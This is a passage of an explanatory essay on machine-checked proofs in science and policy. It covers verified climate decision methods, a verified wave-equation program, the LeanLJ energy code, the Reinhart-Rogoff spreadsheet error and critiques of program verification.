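Garg's validation reports highlight assumptions that the formalization added to a paper, which for the ratings paper means the trivial condition on *q*. They do not assess the original model's premises, including ones a platform might doubt, such as that a product's quality stays the same and that buyers rate it honestly. This is reasonable in an audit of a translation, but a reader who sees one harmless entry under "additional assumptions" may wrongly conclude that the theorem assumes little else.

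Explicit premises probably restrain their readers while impressing people who haven't read them. They help most when the other side in a dispute uses them. For example, a critic of the first bank model could add losses to it and prove in Lean that the advice changes. The two sides would then agree on both theorems and argue only about how often banks' assets lose 8% of their value, which they would have to check in the banks' accounts.

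## Climate policy: verified methods for choosing under uncertainty

Advice on climate policy is hard to test because nobody can follow one policy for a century and then go back and try another. Nicola Botta of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, Patrik Jansson, Cezar Ionescu and colleagues have therefore tried to guarantee at least the calculation behind the advice. They used the programming language Idris to write a general method for finding the best policy, along with a machine-checked proof that no other policy does better in the problem as stated. Like the verified auction software, the method is a program people can run, but it outputs a recommendation. The problem statement includes probabilities and values, and a small change in either can reverse the recommendation.

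### The parts of a decision problem

The method applies to sequential decision problems, in which someone makes several decisions in a row and sees the result of each before making the next. To specify one, an author has to supply:

- the states that the world can be in;
- the controls, meaning the options available in each state;
- the transitions, which give the possible next states for each option and, usually, their probabilities;
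- the rewards, which put a number on each transition;
- a measure, which turns a range of possible rewards into one number, such as their expected value or the worst of them.

Idris, like Lean and the related language Agda, has dependent types, which means that a type can depend on a value. This lets an author write:

```idris
Policy : (t : Nat) -> Type
Policy t = (x : State t) -> Control t x
```

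Here `Control t x` is the type of the options available at step `t` in state `x`, so a policy must assign every state an option available in that state. If a country that has closed its coal mines can no longer choose to keep them open, a policy that assigns it that option will not compile.

In *The impact of uncertainty on optimal emission policies*, Botta, Jansson and Ionescu (2018) point out that "policy" in plain English can mean either a plan, such as cutting emissions by 2% every year, or a rule. In their theory, a policy is a rule that gives a decision for every state that might arise, including those in which earlier cuts have failed.

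### Two decisions about emissions

This example uses invented numbers. The world starts in a good state, and a government chooses between low and high emissions in each of two periods. A period is worth 10 if it ends with the world in a good state and 4 if it ends with the world in a bad one, and high emissions add 2 in either case. Low emissions keep a good world good. High emissions turn it bad with probability *p*, and a bad world stays bad. The government wants the highest expected total.

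Backward induction, which Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s, solves the last decision first. If *p* is 0.1 and the world is still good at the second decision, low emissions are worth 10 and high emissions are worth 0.9 × 12 + 0.1 × 6 = 11.4. If the world is bad, low emissions are worth 4 and high emissions are worth 6. High emissions are better in both states.

We can now use these results to evaluate the first decision. Low emissions bring 10 and leave a good world, worth another 11.4, for a total of 21.4. High emissions bring 12 + 11.4 with probability 0.9 and 6 + 6 with probability 0.1, for an average of 22.26. The best policy is to choose high emissions both times.

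Changing only *p* reverses this:

| *p* | First decision: low | First decision: high | Second decision, good world: low | Second decision, good world: high | Best choices while the world is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.4 | 22.26 | 10 | 11.4 | high, high |
| 0.2 | 20.8 | 20.64 | 10 | 10.8 | low, high |
| 0.4 | 20 | 18 | 10 | 9.6 | low, low |

The government's values can reverse the advice too. In the middle row, low emissions are slightly better at the first decision. If the government gives the second period less than five sixths of the weight of the first, high emissions are better instead. With ten-year periods, a discount rate above about 1.8% a year is enough. In the top row, a government that judges by the worst case instead of the expected value should choose low emissions both times, because they guarantee 20, while high emissions at the first decision could yield 12.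 The same verified program would certify each of these answers as optimal.

### What the proof guarantees, and a question from the audience

The correctness proof follows the same order as the calculation. It uses Bellman's principle that a best first decision followed by a best policy for the remaining steps gives a best policy for all of them. The empty policy, for zero decisions, is trivially optimal, so by induction the program's answer is optimal for any number of steps. "Optimal" here means that no other policy has a higher value from any starting state. The proof covers every problem of this kind, provided that the number of decisions is fixed in advance and each has finitely many possible results, so a new problem doesn't need a new proof of the algorithm.

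In their 2017 proof, Botta, Jansson and Ionescu took "value" to mean the quantity that backward induction computes, which applies the measure afresh at every step. Textbooks on control theory start instead by adding up the rewards along each possible path, and then apply the measure once to the totals. In 2019, during an introduction to the method at a Belgian university, Marina Martínez Montero asked whether the two quantities were equal.

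Applying a measure once to the total rewards of all possible paths does not always give the same value as applying it step by step, as Brede and Botta (2020) found in *On the Correctness of Monadic Backward Induction*. One of their examples is a toy emissions problem with three decisions and five possible paths, whose total rewards are 7, 5, 5, 3 and 1. If the measure is the sum, applying it once to these totals gives 21, but the stepwise method gives 13. An early reward belongs to several paths, so adding the totals counts it several times, while the stepwise method counts it less often.

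The 2017 proof was valid, and Idris correctly accepted it. But the proof compared policies by a number that was part of the algorithm, while a user would want to compare them by total reward. A person raised the question of whether the first measure was faithful to the second.

Brede and Botta then proved in Idris that the two numbers agree whenever the measure meets three conditions:

1. The measure of a single certain outcome is that outcome.
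2. Measuring in stages, first within each group of outcomes and then across the groups, gives the same result as measuring all the outcomes together.
3. Adding a fixed reward to every possible outcome has the same effect as adding it to the measure.

Expected value and the worst case meet all three. The sum fails the third, because adding 1 to each of two outcomes raises their sum by 2.

The plain average of a list of outcomes fails the second condition, though it is a more tempting choice. Suppose option A leads to one of two situations. The first has one possible reward, 1, and the second has two, 2 and 3. Averaging in stages gives 1 for the first situation and 2.5 for the second, and so 1.75 for A. Averaging all three rewards at once gives 2. If option B has a guaranteed reward of 1.9, backward induction selects B, and the 2017 theorem would have certified that choice, even though A has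 the higher average over all paths.

B is not obviously the wrong choice. The stepwise figure of 1.75 is the expected value if the two situations are equally likely, and 2 is the expected value if the three paths are. Whoever states the problem has to decide which is meant, and can do so by giving the probabilities. The median also fails the second condition, even with probabilities. Suppose there are three equally likely situations. Two offer rewards of 0, 5 and 5 with equal chances, and the third always gives 0. The medians of the three situations are 5, 5 and 0, and the median of those is 5, but the median of all nine equally likely rewards is 0. So a policymaker who cares about the median outcome cannot rely on this theorem.

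The original theory already required that improving an outcome never lower the measure. Botta and colleagues warn that the most probable outcome, a measure an adviser might well report, breaks this rule. Suppose the payoff is 10 with probability 0.4, 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.3. The most probable payoff is 10. If the 0 improves to 1, a payoff of 1 has probability 0.6, and the measure falls from 10 to 1.

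Brede and Botta leave open whether their three conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They credit an anonymous reviewer with suggesting weaker conditions than their original ones, which extended the theorem to more problems. According to *Subtree perfectness, backward induction, and normal-extensive form equivalence* (2011), when a choice rule does not reduce everything to one number, optimal decisions may not be equivalent to each other, so an algorithm can't simply keep one and discard the rest.

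### When should emissions fall?

In their 2018 paper, Botta and colleagues applied the method to a larger emissions problem, which they call "stylized" because it is not meant to be realistic. A single decision maker chooses low or high emissions for the whole world nine times. Each period is worth 1 in a good world and 0.5 in a bad one. High emissions add 0.3. Low emissions add 0.2 if efficient technology for cutting them is available and 0.1 if it is not.

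In the version without uncertainty, the technology arrives after four decisions, and the world turns permanently bad after more than four periods of high emissions. The best policy chooses high emissions four times, then low emissions four times while the technology makes them cheaper, and finally high emissions again. It earns 11.3, compared with 9.7 for high emissions throughout. The final return to high emissions is a side effect of stopping after nine periods, since the total does not include later damage. Botta and colleagues suggest that a realistic model could penalize leaving the world in an unsustainable condition.

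The paper's text mistakenly gives the probability of staying in a good world as 0 below the emissions threshold and 1 above it, but the results require the reverse. As in the chemists' manuscript on adsorption, the mistake is in prose that no program checks.

Botta and colleagues then added three kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty about whether decisions take effect mattered most. They assumed that a decision to keep emissions at their current level succeeds with probability 0.9, and a decision to change them with probability 0.7. On the most likely path under the best policy, cuts now begin after two decisions instead of four. Waiting for cheaper technology is no longer optimal, because a later attempt to cut emissions may fail. If decisions have no effect at all, every policy is optimal.

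Uncertainty about when the technology arrives made little difference, but uncertainty about the threshold delayed the first cut on the most likely path by one decision. They modeled this uncertainty as a 10% chance per period of turning bad below the threshold and a 10% chance of staying good above it, and they conclude that it makes early cuts less rewarding.

That conclusion depends on how they modelled the uncertainty. With uncertainty added, staying below the threshold lowers the risk in each period from 90% to 10%, rather than from 100% to 0%, so cuts also achieve less on average. Someone who was unsure where the threshold lies might start cutting earlier, to be safe. Botta and colleagues mention that they changed the probabilities symmetrically, and that moving the threshold strongly affects the best policy. They also describe their statistics as rudimentary. With all three uncertainties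 included, the problem has 51,200 possible paths. The most likely one, on which the cut comes later, has a probability of only about 6%.

The value of a bad world matters even more. Low emissions reduce the value of a period by at least 0.1, the difference between 0.3 and 0.2. Botta and colleagues deduce that if a period in a bad world were worth 0.9 or more, instead of 0.5, low emissions would never be worthwhile. They tried only a few values between 0.5 and 0.91 because a full analysis would have taken too much computing time.

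### Is it rational to try when success is unlikely?

*Responsibility Under Uncertainty* (Botta, Brede and colleagues, 2023) models a different choice, between starting a "green" transition and delaying it. Each of the model's eight states specifies whether the transition has started, whether the economy is strong or weak, and whether the world is committed to severe effects of climate change. Once the transition has started, it is irreversible, and `Start` and `Delay` are no longer separate options.

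The model has twelve assumed probabilities. A decision takes effect with probability 0.9. A strong economy becomes weak with probability 0.7 if the transition starts and 0.3 if it is delayed. The chance of becoming committed to severe climate change is 0.1 per period once the transition has started. If it has not started, the chance is 0.3 in the first period and 0.7 in each later one. A period scores 1 if it ends with a strong economy and no commitment to severe climate change, and 0 otherwise.

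Over one period, a pocket calculator is enough. A decision to delay earns

0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.468

where the first term is for a delay that takes effect and the second for a transition that starts anyway. A decision to start earns 0.292. Delay is also best over two periods. Over three or more, up to the seven they report, the certified best decision is to start. Botta and colleagues think of a period as roughly a decade, so a government that looks 20 years ahead should delay and one that looks 30 years ahead should start, with the same science in both cases.

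The goal has a similar effect. The reward is the same for a weak economy as for a commitment to severe climate change, and it is no lower for both together than for either alone. If only climate change counted, starting would be best even over one period, by 0.88 to 0.72.

Botta and colleagues measure how much a decision matters by taking the difference in value between the best and worst options and dividing it by the value of the best, assuming that everyone decides optimally afterwards. Over seven periods, the wrong first decision loses about 17% of the attainable value. They then varied the probability that a decision to start takes effect. Starting remained the best option down to a probability of 0.2. The decision mattered most at 0.6, and at 0.2 the wrong choice still lost 10% of the value. They conclude that it is rational over a wide range of uncertainties to do "the right thing"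 even when success is unlikely. Newswise's press release, *Going for an immediate transition to a green economy pays off*, led with this result.

The result follows almost directly from a premise, however. In the model, a failed attempt to start the transition has the same consequences as a delay, so failure carries no penalty. A decision to delay also has a 10% chance of starting the transition by accident. So if a transition is worth having, any attempt with a better than 10% chance of success is the better choice. A real government could lose money and political support on a failed attempt. With a 20% chance of success, starting beats delaying in the model by about 0.115 over seven periods, where one good period is worth 1. A penalty larger than this on the first attempt alone would make delay the best choice.

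### Probabilities and value judgements

Climate science can inform some of the premises in these models. Others are about what people want, and more measurements will not settle them.

| Premise | What could inform or decide it |
|---|---|
| Chance that a decision takes effect | political scientists and historians |
| Chance that the economy recovers | economists, statistics, simulations |
| Chance of becoming committed to severe climate change | climate models |
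| What counts as a harm, and how much | value judgement |
| How far ahead to look, and how much to discount | mostly value judgement |
| Expected value, worst case or another measure | value judgement |

The 2023 paper suggests sources like these for its probabilities, but its authors chose the numbers themselves. Some premises combine an estimate with a judgment. A climate model can estimate the chance of a given amount of warming, but someone has to decide how much warming is "severe".

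Larger models also mix empirical uncertainties with value judgments. Integrated assessment models, which combine the climate with the economy, help governments set carbon taxes. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) discusses three of their uncertain parameters together: the discount rate, climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms for a given increase in carbon dioxide), and the damage function (which turns warming into economic losses). Better observations can narrow the range for climate sensitivity, but the discount rate depends partly on how much people today should care about people in 2150, which observations cannot determine. Botta and colleagues cite the economist Robert Pindyck, who found that plausible choices of such parameters lead to very different estimates of the cost of a tonne of carbon. Pindyck argued that the models "create a perception of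 knowledge and precision that is illusory".

The choice of measure may matter as much as discounting, though it gets less attention. *Selection of climate policies under the uncertainties in the Fifth Assessment Report* (2015) ranked limits on total carbon emissions, using the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's estimates of costs, warming and damage. It found that attitudes to uncertainty were as important as the discount factor. The two-decision example above shows how this can happen, since the worst case and the expected value led to opposite decisions.

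By the measure in the 2023 paper, the second decision matters more than the first, 0.57 against 0.17, if the world is still uncommitted with a strong economy and no transition. Botta and colleagues warn against taking this to mean that the present generation has little responsibility. The next generation may not be in such a good position, which has only a 44% chance in the model even if the first decision is to delay. They also note that their goal omits fairness between generations, and such an omission can be harder to notice than a disputed value. A policy can therefore be optimal even if it leaves later people with fewer options or harder decisions.

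### What a policymaker gains

The case for a certificate is strongest when there are many possible policies. In the nine-decision problem, the last decision can arise in up to 72 states, with two options in each. That gives as many as 2⁷² rules for that decision alone, too many to compare by testing. A proof covers every rule and rules out programming errors in the search for the best policy, though not rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

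Botta and colleagues go further, arguing that formal methods and verified computation are the only source of guarantees an adviser can offer, because people cannot test global climate policy by trying it, as they can with engineering advice. This is true of guarantees, but a policymaker has other reasons to trust or distrust advice, such as how well a climate model reproduces past temperatures. For a model with eight states, the main source of doubt was also probably the probabilities rather than the search for the best policy.

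A more practical benefit is that the assumptions have to be written down where others can change them. Because writing a reward function is difficult for people who don't program, the 2023 paper includes a small language for goals:

```idris
goal = Avoid isCommitted && Avoid isDisrupted
```

A negotiator can read this line, object that it gives no extra weight to climate damage, and ask for a new calculation. Botta and colleagues hope that seeing how a decision can be crucial under one goal and irrelevant under another will make climate negotiations more rational and collaborative. They report no trial with negotiators. The language also handles only yes-or-no conditions so far, although damage to real economies and climates varies by degree.

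They acknowledge that such a specification is far from ordinary policy advice, and say they do not aim to recommend climate actions. They write that an engineer usually knows what a decision is supposed to achieve, but that there is little agreement on how to value the risks of climate change. They borrow the ecologist Garrett Hardin's phrase to say that the problem of deciding what is fair or just "has no technical solution", and add that verified decision making cannot avoid this problem either.

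An optimal policy does not guarantee a good result. Botta and colleagues give the example of a driver who leaves a motorway to avoid a traffic jam and then has an accident on the side road. Leaving was still the best choice given the information available. In the two-decision example with *p* = 0.1, the certified policy leaves the world in a bad state 19% of the time.

The models also treat humanity as one decision maker. Each country can gain by leaving emissions cuts to others, so a policy that is best for the world may not be best for any of the governments asked to carry it out. In 2018, Botta and colleagues knew of no theory that could compute optimal policies for several countries making repeated decisions under uncertainty. The models represent all of this politics with a single number, such as 0.9, for the chance that a decision takes effect.

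## Computer models: proofs about code and errors outside the code

The emissions problems had few enough states for a computer to check them all. Most scientific models, such as those behind weather forecasts, are programs that solve equations only approximately, so a proof about one has to show how far its output can be from the true solution. Boldo, Clément and colleagues gave such a proof for a short program written in C in *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (2011; journal version 2013). They believed it was the first program of this kind to be fully machine-checked.

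### A vibrating string on a grid

The program computes the motion of a string tied down at both ends. If *p*(*x*, *t*) is the displacement of the point *x* at time *t*, and *c* is the speed at which waves travel along the string, the wave equation is

∂²*p*/∂*t*² = *c*² ∂²*p*/∂*x*²

In words, the more sharply the string curves at a point, the faster that point accelerates. A computer cannot follow infinitely many points, so the program divides the string into intervals of length Δ*x* and time into steps of length Δ*t*. It computes the displacement of grid point *i* at step *k* + 1 from the two steps before:

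*p*(*i*, *k*+1) = 2*p*(*i*, *k*) − *p*(*i*, *k*−1) + *a*[*p*(*i*+1, *k*) − 2*p*(*i*, *k*) + *p*(*i*−1, *k*)]

where *a* = (*c*Δ*t*/Δ*x*)². Suppose that *a* is ¼ and a point has been at height 1 for two steps, while its neighbours are now at 0.8. The formula moves it to 0.9.

Replacing the equation by this formula causes what numerical analysts call the method error. Boldo, Clément and colleagues (2012), in *Trusting Computations*, bounded it in three steps:

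1. They put the exact solution into the grid formula. It doesn't quite fit, but the mismatch shrinks in proportion to Δ*x*² + Δ*t*².
2. They defined a grid version of the string's energy and proved that only an outside force can change it. This energy controls the size of the motion only if *c*Δ*t* is less than Δ*x*, which means that a wave travels less than one grid interval per time step.
3. The difference between the exact and the computed solution obeys the same grid formula, with the mismatch acting as an outside force. A small force adds little energy, so the difference stays small.

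The method error is therefore at most a constant times Δ*x*² + Δ*t*², so halving both Δ*x* and Δ*t* cuts this bound to a quarter. Textbooks usually justify the third step by citing a general result, the Lax equivalence theorem. Boldo and colleagues thought that this theorem was too hard to formalize and that assuming it would jeopardize the whole proof, so they proved the special case they needed. They also had to make sure that the same constant works for every point and every time, a requirement that papers on the subject seldom discuss. The faulty Higgs theorem failed because there was no such constant.

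### Rounding errors

The computer stores each number to about 16 significant digits, so it makes a small rounding error at almost every operation. Boldo and colleagues proved that each use of the formula adds an error of at most 78 × 2⁻⁵², or about 0.00000000000002. In a simple analysis, the bound on the accumulated error doubles at every step. After about 50 steps, the bound would be useless because it would be as large as the displacement of the string.

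In fact the errors largely cancel. Because the grid formula is linear, each rounding error travels along the string as a tiny wave of its own, by the same formula. An error made *m* steps ago therefore reaches a given point multiplied by some weight. The weights for all the positions where the error might have arisen are never negative, and they add up to *m* + 1. The total rounding error after *k* steps is then at most

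78 × 2⁻⁵² × (1 + 2 + … + (*k* + 1)) = 78 × 2⁻⁵³ × (*k* + 1)(*k* + 2)

After 1,000 steps this is still less than a hundred-millionth.

One lemma in this argument, that the weights are never negative, has only a proof on paper. Boldo and colleagues decided that formalizing the results it uses about special polynomials was not worth the amount of work required. The gap matters little, because replacing the lemma with a cruder estimate of the weights would make the bound only about four times larger.

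### How the two bounds combine

The total error is at most the sum of the two bounds. For a typical error along the string, this gives

total error ≤ *C*₁(Δ*x*² + Δ*t*²) + *C*₂/Δ*t*²

A finer grid makes the first term smaller but the second larger, because the program takes more steps and rounds more often. For a string of length 1 simulated for one unit of time, *C*₂ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. If we assume the first term is 100Δ*t*², the bounds are as follows.

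| Δ*t* | Method error | Rounding error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10⁻² | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻² |
| 0.001 | 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.0001 | 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.00001 | 10⁻⁸ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |

In this example, moving from the third row to the fourth takes ten times as many time steps and makes the guaranteed error bound about 80 times larger. The actual error can be much smaller than the bound.

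### Tools and effort

This work required several tools. Boldo and colleagues first added comments to the C code in a formal language, stating what should be true at each stage. The program Frama-C, with its add-ons, then turned the code and comments into 150 theorems that together imply that the code is correct. Some theorems rule out crashes, for example by showing that the code never reads past the end of an array. Automatic provers handled about 90% of the theorems about crashes, but only about half of the theorems that connect the code to the mathematics. People proved the rest in Coq (now Rocq). One of the automatic provers, Gappa, specializes in rounding and produces proofs that Coq can recheck. A reader has to trust Coq's kernel, Frama-C's translation, and the automatic provers other than Gappa.

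The part of the program that does the calculation is a few dozen lines long. Verifying it took several person-months, more than 16,000 lines of Coq and about three lines of formal comments for every line of code. In 2012, Boldo and colleagues called this effort "huge, if not frightening", and could hardly imagine verifying a large aircraft's software this way. Krippendorf and colleagues report that AI coding agents are now rapidly reducing the effort needed for formalization, at least in physics.

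### What the string proof leaves out

Boldo and colleagues started from the wave equation and did not ask whether it suits a real string. The equation ignores gravity and friction, and it assumes that the string is perfectly elastic and that waves travel at the same speed everywhere. Without friction the string's energy never decreases, so an accurate solution shows it vibrating forever, whereas a real guitar string soon stops.

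A less obvious premise is that the exact solution is smooth. It appears in the code's comments as an axiom that certain polynomials closely approximate the solution near every point. But plucking a string pulls it into a corner, and in the exact solution that corner never smooths out. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a plucked string, although the program will still run and print an answer.

A separate function gives the starting shape of the string. Boldo and colleagues stated how this function must behave but supplied no code for it. They verified the C code as written, not the machine instructions that a compiler produces from it.

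### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

The chemists who formalized the adsorption theories chose to set rounding aside. *Benchmarking Energy Calculations Using Formal Proofs* presents their Lean program LeanLJ, which calculates the energy of a box of molecules by applying the Lennard-Jones formula to every pair and adding up the results. To imitate a large sample, the program surrounds the box with copies of itself and measures the distance to the nearest copy of each molecule. If the box has length *L* and two molecules are a distance *d* apart along it, the program replaces *d* by

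*d* − *L* × round(*d*/*L*)

For *d* = 0.9*L* this gives −0.1*L*, because a copy of the second molecule lies just beyond the opposite wall.

Lean can prove theorems about this formula for real numbers, but it cannot run the formula on them because they have infinitely many digits. It can run the formula on floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers use, but these do not always obey the ordinary laws of algebra. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 does not equal 0.3 in standard floating-point arithmetic. The group therefore wrote each function once, for any type of number that supports operations such as addition, multiplication and rounding. They proved theorems about the function for real numbers and ran the same function on floating-point numbers.

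This rules out mistakes in copying a formula from the proof to the program, but a theorem about real numbers may not hold for floating-point numbers. For real numbers, (10¹⁶ + *x*) − 10¹⁶ always equals *x*, and Lean can prove this. But when *x* = 1, a computer using standard double precision returns 0. The group reasonably argues that rounding is usually insignificant in molecular simulations, but this judgement is not part of the proof.

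The group lists several other ways the program could still be wrong. Someone has to specify in Lean which floating-point operation corresponds to which real-number operation. If that person linked `round` to an operation that always rounds down, the two molecules above would stay 0.9*L* apart, and every theorem would remain true. The group sometimes ran a version of a function that existed only for floating-point numbers, so no proof applied to it, and Lean gave no warning. Lean would also accept a wrong user-supplied value for σ, the fixed length in the Lennard-Jones formula.

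One of these gaps caused an error. An early version of the program failed to read all the atoms from a file and so calculated the wrong energy. A comparison with reference values revealed the error, but the proofs did not. The finished program agrees with energies published by NIST, the American standards institute, for boxes of 30, 200, 400 and 800 particles. The group writes that its confidence comes from the theorems, not from this agreement, and that LeanLJ is a more reliable benchmark than NIST's. That may be true of the formulas, but the file error suggests that the reliability of the whole program owes a good deal to the tests.

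The printed paper itself contains an error, because its theorem that the energy is zero beyond a cutoff distance lists the four inputs in a different order from the printed definition. The theorem is false under that definition, so the order in the actual code presumably matches. Swapping the inputs would not in itself cause an error in Lean, because all four are plain real numbers, but the proof would fail.

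LeanLJ computes one component of a simulation, the energy of molecules in fixed positions, and doesn't yet move them. The surface-area program by Ugwuanyi and colleagues is also a single component, as is the policy search in the emissions work, which contained no climate simulation. Ugwuanyi and colleagues also mention SciLean, a project for scientific computing in Lean, and TorchLean, which applies the idea to neural networks.

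### The average that was wrong by 2.3 points

The 2010 paper *Growth in a Time of Debt*, by the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff, can be used to test how much such checks would catch in research that affects policy. They sorted the years from 1946 to 2009 in 20 advanced economies into four groups by the ratio of public debt to annual output (GDP). Average growth was between 2.8% and 4.1% in the three lower groups but −0.1% where debt exceeded 90% of GDP. Politicians cited the paper in favour of cutting deficits, and Paul Ryan's budget plan for the US House of Representatives called its evidence "conclusive".

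Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, could not reproduce the result from the public data, so they asked for the working spreadsheet. From it they calculated an average of 2.2% instead of −0.1%. They traced the difference to four causes:

- A formula covered rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark.
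- The calculation omitted the first years after the war for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, all with debts above 90%.
- Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's growth first and then averaged the countries, so one year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain.
- Someone copied New Zealand's figure of −7.6% as −7.9%.

Herndon and colleagues recalculated the average for each combination of the first three:

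| What differs from their own calculation | Average growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| nothing | 2.2% |
| spreadsheet range | 1.9% |
| omitted years | 1.9% |
| equal weight for each country | 1.9% |
| range and omitted years | 1.7% |
| range and equal weights | 1.4% |
| omitted years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| all three | 0.0% |
| all three and the copying mistake | −0.1% |

Each of the first three lowers the average by only 0.3 points on its own, but together they lower it by 2.2. The main reason is New Zealand, which grew by an average of 2.6% a year over its five years of high debt. The omissions leave only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%, and equal weighting makes that year count for one seventh of the result.

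The gap can therefore be divided in more than one way. One fair method is to introduce the three changes in every possible order and average the effect of each. By this method, the spreadsheet range accounts for about 0.3 points, the omitted years for 0.9 and the weighting for 1.0. The copying mistake adds the remaining 0.1.

### What a specification would have exposed

If Reinhart and Rogoff had written a formal specification of the average and tried to prove that their calculation met it, the proof would have failed because the formula skipped Belgium. It would also have failed if the calculation had changed −7.6 to −7.9, but not if someone had typed in the wrong figure as data. Counting the countries would have exposed the wrong range too, with much less work.

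A specification requiring "all years with data" would have exposed the omitted years, but one listing the years for each country could have contained the same omissions. Reinhart and Rogoff's correction, *Errata* (2013), added New Zealand's figures for 1948 and 1949 because a summary table with the original spreadsheet had shown those years as part of the sample. A specification based on that table would have exposed their omission.

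No proof would have exposed the weighting as an error, because averaging by country and averaging by year are both legitimate calculations. If one country grows by 2.4% a year for 19 years and another shrinks by 7.6% in a single year, the average across countries is −2.6% and the average across years is 1.9%. To write a specification, Reinhart and Rogoff would have had to state which average they meant, and readers might then have objected sooner. Herndon and colleagues complain that neither version of the 2010 paper justified the choice.

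Rogoff (2013), in *FAQ on Herndon, Ash and Pollin's Critique*, defends weighting countries equally as normal in international finance, because it stops one country's peculiarities from dominating. Successive years in one country also resemble each other, so 19 years are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. Herndon and colleagues accept that this might justify giving Britain less than 19 times New Zealand's weight, but see no reason to weight them equally. A compromise between weighting by country and weighting by year seems better than either, but a proof assistant cannot determine what the weights should be.

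### The economists' reply

In a response to their critics, Reinhart and Rogoff (2013) admitted the spreadsheet error but denied selective omission. They explained that research in old archives requires constant judgements about which figures to trust. They had also left out Spain in the 1960s, when its low debt and fast growth would have strengthened their case. Herndon and colleagues object that the sample kept the United States for the same early post-war years, when its economy was mostly shrinking.

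Reinhart and Rogoff also replied that they had always relied on the median, which one extreme year hardly affects, and that their longer 2012 paper already gave an average of 2.3%. This is a fair point about their later work, but the spreadsheet error affected the medians too. With their own corrections and weighting, median growth is 2.9% for debts between 60% and 90% of GDP and 2.5% above that. The difference is 0.4 points, whereas the 2010 paper had reported about one point.

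The average still depended on the choice of data after the code was corrected. Fixing the spreadsheet range raised it to 0.3%. Adding the two missing years for New Zealand raised it further, to 1.0% with the growth figures the economists had originally used and to 2.0% with a different historical series. The original series shows New Zealand's economy booming in 1950 and shrinking in 1951, while the other puts the boom in 1951. The choice between two sources for one small country therefore changed the result by one percentage point, about three times as much as the spreadsheet error did.

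Even a perfect average would not show whether debt slows growth or slow growth increases debt. Slow growth could plausibly increase debt, because recessions reduce tax revenue and raise spending. Reinhart and Rogoff call causality the "frontier question" and point out that periods of high debt last 23 years on average, too long for recessions alone to explain.

### Do program proofs need readers?

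Long before this, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis questioned the value of program proofs in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979). They argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, explained it to each other, simplified it and used the result elsewhere, not merely because a proof exists. They thought nobody would do this for the proof of a program, which is long and dull. The 16,000 lines of Coq about the vibrating string fit that description.

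The best reply is that a kernel can check the proofs that are dull to read. Boldo and colleagues put the kernel of HOL Light, another proof assistant, at 200 lines. People can examine that code closely and then reuse the kernel for every proof. Shared libraries also get the kind of use that De Millo and colleagues wanted. According to Krippendorf and colleagues, Lean's library Mathlib had 772 contributors in September 2026, and people review each addition in addition to Lean checking it.

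But De Millo and colleagues also pointed out that people first describe informally what they want from a program, so the step from that description to a formal specification has to be informal too. The reply about kernels does not address this. Boldo and colleagues give the example of a random-number generator whose specification requires only a result between 0 and 1, so a function that always returns the same number in that range meets it.

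The debt paper gives each side some support. Its wrong formula remained for three years, even though the paper had attracted more than 500 citing works and other search results by April 2013. A machine could have found the error at once. But it took human readers to question the weighting, and they could do so only after seeing the spreadsheet.

### Can a proof cover a physical machine?

The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). A proof can establish facts about an abstract program, but a running program is a physical process. No proof can guarantee what a particular machine will do, because it is an empirical question whether the machine will behave as the proof assumes.

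In the early 1990s, some of Intel's Pentium processors divided certain numbers wrongly, giving 1.33374 instead of 1.33382 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. A verified program running on one of these chips would have printed the wrong answer too. Boldo and colleagues list similar dangers, including faulty compilers, malicious software and stray radiation that changes a bit in memory.

Defenders of verification can accept all this and add the premise that the computer carries out the program's instructions correctly. If it does, the error stays within the bound. Unverified programs need the same premise, so proving the code correct still removes a source of error. Chip makers now make that premise more likely to hold by using formal proofs to check the design of their arithmetic circuits, although these proofs cannot rule out a defect in a particular chip.

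Fetzer's point applies more strongly to the premises of a scientific model than to the computer that runs it. Engineers can test a processor on billions of divisions, but Herndon and colleagues had a total of only 110 years of high debt across ten countries to judge its effect on growth.

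## Safety arguments: separating doubts about logic from doubts about evidence

Before an aircraft flies or a nuclear reactor starts up, a regulator has to decide whether to rely on claims about how the physical machine will behave. Tests alone cannot settle this. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) gives the target for the most critical aircraft software as a failure chance of about one in a billion per hour. To be 95% confident from testing that the software meets this target, engineers would have to run it for three billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine about 340,000 years.

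Many industries use a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Its evidence includes test reports, design analyses and records of past operation. Developers can instead follow a standard that prescribes what to test and document, but then nobody writes down why those steps make the system safe. A safety case makes this reasoning explicit, though it can be so long that reviewers miss its flaws. An official review of the loss of the British military aircraft Nimrod XV230 over Afghanistan in 2006 found serious flaws in its safety case.

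### Two kinds of doubt

John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, thinks reviewers can have only two kinds of concern about a safety argument. In *Logic and Epistemology in Safety Cases* (2013), he calls them logic doubt and epistemic doubt. Logic doubt is about whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Epistemic doubt is about what people know of the system and its surroundings, such as whether they have found all the hazards. Rushby proposes using a proof assistant to largely eliminate logic doubt, so that experts can spend their time on the premises.

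Rushby (2010), in *Formalism in Safety Cases*, tried this on a small example with PVS, SRI's proof assistant. The example is a control system with three hazards, and the main rule is that the system is safe if it handles every hazard. In outline, the list of hazards enters the argument like this:

```
good_doc(hazard_report) IMPLIES all_hazards(system) = {: H1, H2, H3 :}
```

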